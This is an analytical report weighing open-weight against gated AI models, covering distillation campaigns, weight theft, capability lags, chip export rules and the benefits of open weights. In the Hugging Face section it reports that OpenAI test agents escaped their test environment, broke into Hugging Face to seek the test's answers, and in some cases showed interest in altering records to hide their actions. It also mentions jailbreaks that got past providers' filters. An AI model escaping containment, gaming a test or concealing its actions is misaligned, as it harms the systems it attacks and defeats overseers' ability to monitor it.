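Detection often comes too late to prevent harm. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The suspected Russian spies took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Suspending an account also doesn't undo work the model has already done. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* describes one user, probably from a Chinese defence manufacturer, who prepared a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo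 system. Another user built about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and attacks on air defences.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. All the cyber cases in its September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company points to the stronger cyber safeguards on Fable and Mythos, but these models were also newer, so attackers had had less time to use them.

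### Distillation campaigns

Distillers should be easier to notice than other abusers because they need so many answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects to competitors secretly distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts. In February 2026, it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 such accounts. Its September figures for five companies total about 190 million exchanges.

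| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
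| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic's count for Alibaba changed greatly over the summer. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that in June Anthropic told American senators and officials about nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The two periods overlap, so the figures cannot be added. Some of the difference must come from later traffic, and some may come from traffic Anthropic had not yet identified.

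Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A usage limit might catch that. Moonshot's campaign was much harder to detect. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi model. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, which is fewer than six per account per day. The customers had written the requests for their own purposes, so the wording would not have looked unusual, and neither would the volume from any one account. Anthropic had to link the accounts to detect the campaign.

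The distillers mainly wanted the reasoning Claude writes out before it answers, because this makes especially good training material. Anthropic had been hiding the full text of this reasoning. One competitor tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting it, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. AISI's researchers had advised developers to watch for this kind of repeated probing.

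OpenAI made a similar accusation in February 2026, when it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. VOA reports that OpenAI later said it had disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

The accused companies have mostly said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations. VOA reports that Moonshot has since told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American claims and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about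 the United States*. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, July 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the claims about K3.

Anthropic published a much more detailed account two months later. It had attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, payment methods and account details that matched senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check this without Anthropic's records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and supports tighter export controls on China. Moonshot's reported denial concerns why K3 is good. Moonshot could be right about that and still have collected millions of Claude's answers, which would be enough to show that gated access did not fully hold.

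Anthropic has since strengthened its defences. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes limits on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and penalties for persistent abusers, who may have to pay even for blocked requests. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from "early evidence" that the amount of harvested data had fallen by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

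Even a reduction of this size could leave a lot of data. If exchanges fell in the same proportion, a 90% cut would leave 19 million of the 190 million, more than the February total. A 99% cut would leave 1.9 million, about twelve times what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic's research found that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The company also cannot count extraction it fails to detect, so its count would fall further if a distiller found a new disguise.

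Better enforcement costs the developer money. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. A developer short of cash would be tempted to investigate its heaviest users less thoroughly.

### Theft of weights

A thief who copies the weights avoids every part of the gate. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 ways to steal weights. They also defined five levels of security by the attackers each would probably stop:

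1. amateurs
2. professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by the leading state cyber agencies
5. the highest-priority operations of the most capable states

They judged that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would probably require help from a government's security agencies.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced security measures meant to stop criminals and other non-state groups, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically. One of these measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Copying it would take a little over two hours at 125 megabytes per second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte per second, which would give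 the company longer to notice a theft.

Such limits do not help when a developer gives the files to someone else. In January 2024 a version of a model from Mistral, a French developer, appeared online, and the company said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. A state that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to publish them, so outsiders might never learn of the theft. A developer with the level of protection Anthropic said it had in 2025 could expect to keep its weights from most criminals, but not from a major state that made stealing them a priority.

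### Whether a leaky gate is worth having

Gated access can be worth having even if some people get past it, because most opportunistic users will not spend seven hours on a jailbreak or buy accounts from a proxy service. Users who go to that effort leave records, which Anthropic used to warn victims and strengthen its safeguards.

On a sceptical reading, determined actors get through anyway, and the attempt to stop them burdens honest users. *Model Panic*, from the American think tank the R Street Institute, argues that the real question is whether a gate controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. Honest users, including security researchers, face extra refusals, and users also lose privacy. Moonshot's customers did not know that Anthropic could see their requests, some of which contained passwords and surveillance footage. The institute also points to June 2026, when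 the US Commerce Department had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shut down worldwide for 18 days over cyber risk.

Both readings can be correct for different actors, so the most useful test would compare those actors. An outside body could recruit people from each of the four tiers that Tse and colleagues distinguish, from ordinary users to well-resourced actors. It would give them a harmless task that requires the same skills as a harmful one, and the developer could suspend them as it would anyone else. A second group would attempt the task with the best open-weight model. If ordinary users failed with the hosted model but succeeded with the open one, gated access would be deterring the people it can realistically deter. If professional teams did equally well with both, gated access would be doing little to stop them. The test would also show what share of the planted campaigns the developer catches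 and how much of the task each team finishes before it is suspended.

Developers should also report false alarms per person, because a low rate per request can still affect many people. If Anthropic's upper limit of 0.1% applied independently to every request, someone sending 1,000 requests a month would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block that month. Real errors probably cluster among people whose honest work resembles misuse, so an average would understate how often they are blocked.

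Where blocked users go next also matters. Z.AI, which helped write the risk framework for open weights, first tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities. Anthropic says Z.AI gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose protections it considered weaker. Fable's safeguards held against a well-equipped competitor, but a count of blocked requests on Fable alone would have missed the data Z.AI then collected from the other two models.

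## Finding out who already has an equivalent model

Z.AI could give up on Fable because it had two other models to turn to. Withholding a model mainly hinders attackers who have no such alternative, so before deciding whether to publish weights, a developer needs to know who already has an equivalent and how soon everyone else could get one.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method from computer security to estimate the risk that open models add. One of its worked examples was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find exploitable flaws in other software.

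1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. In this case they range from individual hackers to states.
2. **Estimate the risk without open models.** Attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them.
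3. **List the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools on their own code, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
4. **Look for evidence that open models add risk.** In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated this search with an open model. They also doubted that the provider of a gated model could reliably spot such misuse, because honest researchers make the same requests.
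5. **Ask how easily defenders could adapt.** Language models had already extended the reach of a popular fuzzer, and defenders have better access than attackers to their own systems.
6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not sharply change the balance between attack and defence.

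Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models ran on a laptop, anyone could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and victims had already suffered harm. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

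The cyber example needs redoing with evidence from 2026. The ARTEX campaign now belongs in step 4, but only for intrusion. Kapoor and colleagues warn against lumping different cyber threats together, and a model that helps run an intrusion may be no better at discovering new flaws.

Step 4 also depends on the baseline, which can be the world as it stands or a hypothetical alternative to the release. For a choice between open weights and gated access, the most useful alternative is the same model under gated access as it works in practice, including the jailbreaks and stolen accounts that get past the controls.

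### How far open models trail gated ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best gated ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

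That test is generous to open models. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the scores, and an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag grew to six months. Six months may still be an underestimate. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones, and the leading gated developers do not always release their best models.

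AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch's figure for the overall gap had risen slightly from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to problems that usually require a decade of security experience. It also had the models attack simulated networks. One of these attacks, on a company's network, had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

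| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable gated model on the short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Cost per short task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 | $0.28, against $12.50 |
| Progress through the simulated company network | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
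| Cost of one full-length network run | About $46, against $85 for Opus | $1.19, against $85 for Opus |

At these prices, an attacker could buy 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro for the cost of one run of Opus. Extra runs help if the model fails partly by chance, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan.

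AISI did little to draw out the open models' best performance, so it probably understated their ability slightly. But its test networks had no active defenders. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It says the results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two gated models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Kimi K3 apparently had not made such a jump by August. The Decoder reports that in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

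In late November, Tom's Hardware estimated the gap at up to nine months. It raised Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months to allow for new limits on computing power and distillation, but gave no calculation, so the figure is better read as a forecast than a measurement. The same article cites an Epoch comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The gap has therefore probably grown since the summer, but by an uncertain amount.

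### Why the lag is not an attacker's waiting time

A lag of four months means that the best open model matches a gated model released four months earlier. An attacker cannot infer from it when an open model will match today's best gated model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not show how long open models would need to gain those nine points.

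The lag also depends on which ability an attacker needs. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lag can vary even more within a single attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through the first 11 of 32 steps in an attack on AISI's simulated company network, then stalled. An attacker who needs help with only those 11 steps already has a substitute, but one who needs help with all 32 could wait much longer than the average lag.

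*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) defines a substitute model by the task it has to perform. The delay from withholding a model ends when an actor can first use a model that is adequate for a specified capability over the period that matters to the decision. This can happen before any open release if the actor steals an account, or well after one if the actor still has to find hardware.

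### What could widen the gap

Some of the Chinese developers that lead in open-weight models train on American chips that they cannot legally buy. They rented the chips in data centres abroad instead (*BIS Buys a New Toaster*, The National Law Review, 2026). Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required suppliers and data-centre operators to get a licence if a data centre anywhere in the world provides a company headquartered in China with more than a set amount of computing power from advanced American chips.

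The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that linked data centres count together, that renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the rule, and that the rule can cover chips already installed. VOA reports that some operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and that the department will decide case by case.

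Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By a rough calculation, 750 H100s would need a little over seven months to do this if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A developer that stayed just under the limit could therefore still train a model of that size, but would struggle to train a much larger one in time to compete.

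A Reuters report in The Business Times, based on unnamed sources, describes the first delays. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. Better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay, and the rule could postpone the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. One source thought Kimi K4 could be delayed until around the middle of 2027.

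K3 came out in July 2026, so K4 would have been due in January, and the possible delay is about six months. The gap would grow by a similar amount if gated developers kept up their pace and nobody else published a better open model in the meantime, though another developer may well publish one. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in late November and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. The computing limit does not apply to American developers that publish weights, such as Amazon.

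Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation affect the updates between major releases, while limits on computing power affect the long training runs behind new flagship models. Developers have ways around both. Moonshot has reportedly started distilling models from Google and Meta, and Z.AI and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on Chinese chips. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei hardware, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks China's industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

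The rule may not last in its present form. The Commerce Department previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had also backed a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought its existing ones were not enough.

### Downloading a model and running it

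Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own equipment that can run it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the recommended minimum is 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $25,000, so 64 would cost about $1.6 million before servers, power and staff.

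Renting is much cheaper. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 64 chips cost $128 an hour, or about $3,000 a day. A criminal group could afford that for an attack it expected to be profitable. It would still need someone who could set up a model across that many chips, and a company willing to rent it the chips. If it used a company that already hosts K3, it would avoid the technical difficulty but could still be cut off.

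Small models avoid these problems but can do much less. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters and can run on a well-equipped personal computer. According to Tom's Hardware, it scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Developers also distil large open models into small ones, so some of a large model's ability eventually reaches people who cannot run the original.

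For a model as demanding as K3, Commey therefore counts an actor as having access only once it has both the weights and everything needed to run them. A state may reach that point within days of a release, while a small hospital may not reach it until a developer publishes a smaller version that is good enough.

### Routes to a substitute

Open weights are only one way to replace a withheld model. A state could also steal the original, and a hospital could apply for vetted access.

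| Actor | Main routes | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| State | Its own development programme; theft of weights; distillation; large open models on its own hardware | Shortages of chips and skilled staff; the developer's security |
| Criminal group | Stolen or resold accounts; leaked weights; large open models on rented hardware | Account suspensions; the skill needed to run large models |
| Hospital | Vetted access; security products built on gated models; open models run locally or by a host | Eligibility rules; budget; privacy law; lack of specialist staff |
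| Lone attacker | Published jailbreaks; uncensored copies of small open models | Little money or skill; the limits of small models |

Open weights add little for a state that has already stolen an equivalent model, but they give nearly all of the model's capabilities to a lone attacker who could not get past the access controls, provided he can afford the hardware to run it.

Commey combines an actor's routes into one acquisition rate. Suppose a group has two independent routes, and each has a constant chance of succeeding at any moment, with rates λ₁ and λ₂ a year. The probability that the first route has not succeeded by time *t* is e^(−λ₁t), and the second has the same form. The group is still waiting only if both have failed, so the two probabilities multiply:

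e^(−λ₁t) × e^(−λ₂t) = e^(−(λ₁+λ₂)t)

The group's overall rate is therefore λ₁ + λ₂, and its expected wait is 1/(λ₁ + λ₂) years. The rates for any further routes add in the same way.

A better gate delays a criminal group longer when open models are further behind, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an adequate open model takes four months to arrive on average, a rate of 3 a year. The group could also get access through stolen accounts, at a rate of 0.5 a year, or leaked weights, at 0.05. The combined rate is 3.55 a year, so the group's expected wait is 3.4 months. If the developer blocked every stolen account, the wait would rise only to 3.9 months. If an adequate open model instead takes a year on average, the expected wait is 7.7 months, and blocking stolen accounts raises it to 11.4 months.

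A hospital that depends entirely on open models would wait 4 months on average in the first case and 12 in the second. The slower arrival of open models would delay the hospital by 8 months and the criminals by little more than 4. Whether that makes withholding a mistake depends on what the hospital and the criminals would each do with the model.

This arithmetic depends on its assumptions. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or expected waits of about 13 and 17 months, but these are inputs to a model rather than measurements. Routes also affect each other in practice. Blocking distillation slows competitors who train open models on the original model's answers, and one open release can end the wait for many actors on the same day. Rates also can't be added across successive steps within a route, because a group that must obtain the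 weights and then find hardware has to wait for both.

### Small increases that add up

The main objection to judging each release by its marginal risk is that small marginal risks can add up to a large total. Epoch's scores for the five open-weight models below, released over 11 months, show how this can happen.

| Open-weight model | Released | Index score | Uncertainty range | Gain on the row above |
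|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 | – |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 | 3.4 |

Each model's uncertainty range overlaps the previous model's, so each developer could have argued that its release changed little. But the ranges of the first and last models don't overlap, and the total gain was 9.4 points, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index measures general ability, and harmful abilities may have grown faster or slower. Still, a developer that compared each release only with the one before it could likewise miss a large rise in hazard.

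Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the comparison is still correct for each decision. Once Kimi K2.6 is available, withholding an equally capable model does not take K2.6 away from anyone. This argument is good for a developer that is catching up, but weak for a developer whose model would be the most capable open model. That developer might instead predict that a competitor will publish something similar within months. If every leading developer acts on this prediction, together they make it come true. The delays reported for GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 also make such predictions less reliable.

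Developers could reveal the accumulation by comparing every new model with a fixed baseline, either the open models available on one agreed date or what a person can do using a search engine. The method of Kapoor and colleagues permits this because it allows hypothetical baselines. Kimi K2.6 represents a rise of 9.4 points when measured against May 2025, rather than 3.4.

A fixed baseline also has faults, because it can make the latest developer look responsible for increases in risk that others caused, and it becomes less realistic as defences improve. A developer should therefore report a comparison with current models, which shows what withholding the new one would achieve, as well as a comparison with the fixed baseline, which shows how much the total risk has changed.

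Periodic review deals better with changing defences. An outside body would test the most dangerous things people can do with all the open models then available, and judge whether current defences are adequate. If they aren't, it would set a stricter limit for new releases, since nobody can recall the old ones. The last three models in the table came out within five months, so a six-monthly review could have come after all three were released. A review should therefore also begin whenever a new model raises the total by more than an agreed amount.

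## Counting what open weights give defenders, researchers and users

A developer can estimate the benefits of a release in the same way as its marginal risk. The fair comparison is with well-run gated access, including reasonable prices, vetted access for specialists and some fine-tuning. If a hosted model would translate text just as cheaply, cheap translation is not a benefit of open weights.

Tse and colleagues list the benefits of open weights, including outside scrutiny, research, defensive work, privacy, competition and adaptation to neglected languages, but don't quantify them. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, so they turned to comparisons, such as an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. That estimate may not apply to open weights, because programmers can read and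 correct source code but nobody can do the same with a file of weights.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known case for open weights in defence comes from an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The agents used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the company's data-processing system and run code on one of its machines. From there they collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

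The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise, flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with public models.

The security team then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agents had done. It first tried commercial hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The team switched to Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, ran it on the company's own machines, and used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours, when such work usually takes days.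 None of the attack data or credentials left its systems.

The disclosure did not name the models that refused. A fuller report on 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). By then OpenAI (2026) had disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, with reduced refusals and without its usual filters. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

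Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that attackers ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities without having to ask permission (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models. The company's own disclosure is more restrained, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident and adding that this is no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

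The case supports the advice better than it supports Delangue's conclusion. The team was handling an emergency and reported no controlled comparison with other models, or with people working without a model, on the same log, so the time saved is the company's own estimate. GLM-5.2 may also have done little to stop the attack. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the model was mostly used to investigate the attack afterwards, although a Hugging Face employee told CNBC that it helped contain the attack quickly. The case also doesn't show how ordinary attackers get their tools, since OpenAI had removed restrictions from these agents for a test.

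Supporters of gated access reply that defenders should get vetted access, which would remove the refusals without giving everyone the same access. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its vetted programme for cybersecurity after the attack. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes an analyst, Shrenik Kothari, who wants developers to replace blanket refusals with "controlled capability allocation". The article also explains that developers can't trust everyone who claims to be a defender, because attackers have made the same claim to get help.

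Thomas Wolf, another founder of Hugging Face, objects that defenders need tools within hours or even minutes and can't wait for an application to be approved, according to Republic World's *AI vs AI*. But a company that follows Hugging Face's advice to prepare an open model in advance could also apply for vetted access in advance. Open weights would still let that company keep its credentials on its own systems, and no provider could suspend its account in the middle of an attack. Open weights would also serve companies that a vetted programme turns down.

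### Security work in general

*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared 26 models on a benchmark of tasks involving cyber threat intelligence, or information about attackers and their methods. When each model could use up to 300 messages, the open-weight GLM-5.3-flash scored highest, at 0.74, and cost $2. Under the benchmark's usual limit of 70 messages, Kimi K3 led with 0.69 and cost $27. It scored only 0.010 higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, the best gated model, which is well within the margin of error.

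On this test, a defender would lose nothing measurable by choosing open weights, but AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind gated ones at offensive tasks. If both results hold more widely, today's open models help more with analysing threats than with carrying out long attacks, which favours publishing them.

A model's price is a less reliable guide to the total cost of finding and fixing software flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) expects open models to be most useful for parts of the job, such as sorting possible flaws, drafting patches and examining code that its owner can't send to an outside company. It warns that a cheap model can raise the cost if it produces many false reports.

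Suppose a gated model costs $400 to run and reports 20 possible flaws, of which 10 are real. An open model costs $40 and finds the same 10, but among 200 reports. If an engineer must check every report at $50 each, the total is $1,400 for the gated model and $10,040 for the open one. The open model might still save money if it is used first to narrow down the code that the gated model examines.

Commey points out that additional users of a model add protection only when they deploy it. If 20,000 organisations download a model and 2% use it to install fixes, the release protects 400. A vetted programme with 500 members, 80% of which install fixes, protects the same number. These figures are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones. The developer should also record which organisations each approach reaches, because maintainers of little-known software or software in other languages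 may find flaws that selected defenders would never look for.

### Safety and interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Tse and colleagues note that some of this work requires direct access to the weights, which an API does not provide. Published weights also let other scientists repeat an experiment on exactly the same model.

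Some safety research needs weights but not published frontier weights. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own small models to test whether the effects of filtering training data survive fine-tuning, and OpenAI already had the weights of gpt-oss when it tried to make the model dangerous. Other research needs no weights. AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters using only feedback on whether each request was blocked.

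Vetted researchers can also study models that no developer would publish. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to examine how its agents behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. According to ChinaTalk, METR found that at least one in five agents showed interest in altering the records of their actions to hide what they had done. An outsider could not have discovered this by studying a different, open-weight model.

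But OpenAI chose those researchers, and it has since deactivated the prototype and restricted it from research access, so other scientists can't repeat the work. A funder could measure the benefit of openness by counting the published studies that researchers couldn't have done through vetted access, and how many of those needed one of the newest models.

### Privacy and local data

Users of a hosted model have to trust the provider's promise about what it does with their data. Tse and colleagues point to users who can't do this because their data must stay on particular premises, and to users who lack a reliable internet connection. Even an excellent gated service can't replace open weights for these people. Other users could accept a strict contract with a provider, so the added benefit here depends on how many people can't rely on a hosted model.

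*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) gives some idea of how much quality a hospital would lose by choosing open weights. In May 2026 it tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. GLM-5 scored 0.322 for $2.07, and GLM-5.1 scored 0.325 for $3.73. GPT-5.5 cost $38.60, and at least one of three cheaper models (the two GLM models and Claude Sonnet 4.6) scored at least as high.

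These were API prices, though, so they don't show that a hospital can have both low cost and privacy. A hospital gives up the privacy if it sends records to a company that hosts GLM-5.1, and if it buys its own servers it has to pay for equipment and maintenance staff. A small hospital may also protect its servers less well than a large provider would.

### Price and competition

Any company can host an open-weight model, and competition between hosts pushes its price down. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many models. Between May and September 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, about an eighth as much. The open models reached around 90% of the closed models' performance. The study estimated that moving more work to open models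 would be worth about $25 billion a year.

Closed models still processed about 80% of the tokens during those months, probably because customers were paying for reliability and a service that fitted their existing software, and to avoid the cost of switching. A buyer who gives these up to save money gains less than the full price difference. Part of the $25 billion would also be a transfer from developers to their customers, not new wealth.

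A price comparison can also miss some of the benefit of open weights, because gated developers may already charge less to compete with open models. People who never use an open model would then save money too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) examined prices on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Open models offered the best value at low and moderate prices, while gated models made the fewest errors. The paper suggests that competition caused a large fall in price for models within one range of scores, but it could not separate the effect of open weights from that of competition among gated developers.

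Use of open models has grown since then. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories handled 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, although their total use was still rising. The 23% leaves out closed models from other companies, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 80%. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than most businesses. Even so, many of them had apparently found open models good enough for the price.

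### Small languages, specialised trades and shared flaws

A large company has little commercial reason to improve its model for a language with few speakers or a trade with few members. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights make it easier for those communities to fine-tune a model themselves. Developers of gated models can offer fine-tuning too, but they decide which models and methods to allow, and can retire a model that a community has spent months adapting.

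A large gated model may still be better at a language with few speakers than a smaller open model adapted to it. A fair test would have native speakers judge both models on the same tasks, then multiply any advantage of the adapted model by the number of people likely to use it. Without such a test, it is uncertain whether the freedom to adapt a model gives these speakers better quality.

Wide adoption also carries a risk. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rely on a few base models, a bias or security flaw in one of them spreads to everything built on it. Businesses that rely on the same gated model face this danger too, but its developer can correct the flaw for all of them at once. With open weights, outsiders can inspect the model and may discover the flaw sooner.

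Using several open models may offer less protection than it appears to. In the cancer study, GLM-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-Plus gave the same verdict about 80% of the time, despite coming from different companies. The study treats this consistency as an advantage for safety checks, but a doctor who uses one model to check the other could sometimes get the same mistake from both.

### Whether older weights would do

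If year-old weights could provide most of these benefits, honest users would lose little when a developer kept its newest model gated. How far behind they would be depends on who publishes. If the leading gated developers published their own models after a year, users of open weights would be about 12 months behind. If only today's open-weight developers published, also after a year, the existing gap of roughly four to nine months would grow to 16 to 21 months.

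People often keep using older or simpler models even when newer ones are free. Özcan and colleagues report that in July 2025 only five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Downloads measure use imperfectly, since one company may download the same model many times, but the figure suggests that much everyday work does not need the latest weights.

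Frontier science is different. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) says open weights have the advantages of being cheap and running on a university's own computers, but are less useful than frontier models for theoretical physics. It estimates that they usually trail frontier models by six months to a year, and warns that institutions would disadvantage theorists by making them rely on open models alone. Year-old weights would leave these researchers further behind, although vetted access to a gated model could meet most of their needs.

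The Hugging Face incident doesn't settle whether defenders need recent open weights. GLM-5.2 was about a month old at the time. Under a one-year rule, the team would have had to use something like the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 instead. Hugging Face could test the difference by giving its log to both models and to a hosted model under vetted access, then comparing how long each took and how many stolen credentials each missed.

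| Benefit | Would weights a year old be enough? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating an attack | Unknown | One incident, with a model about a month old |
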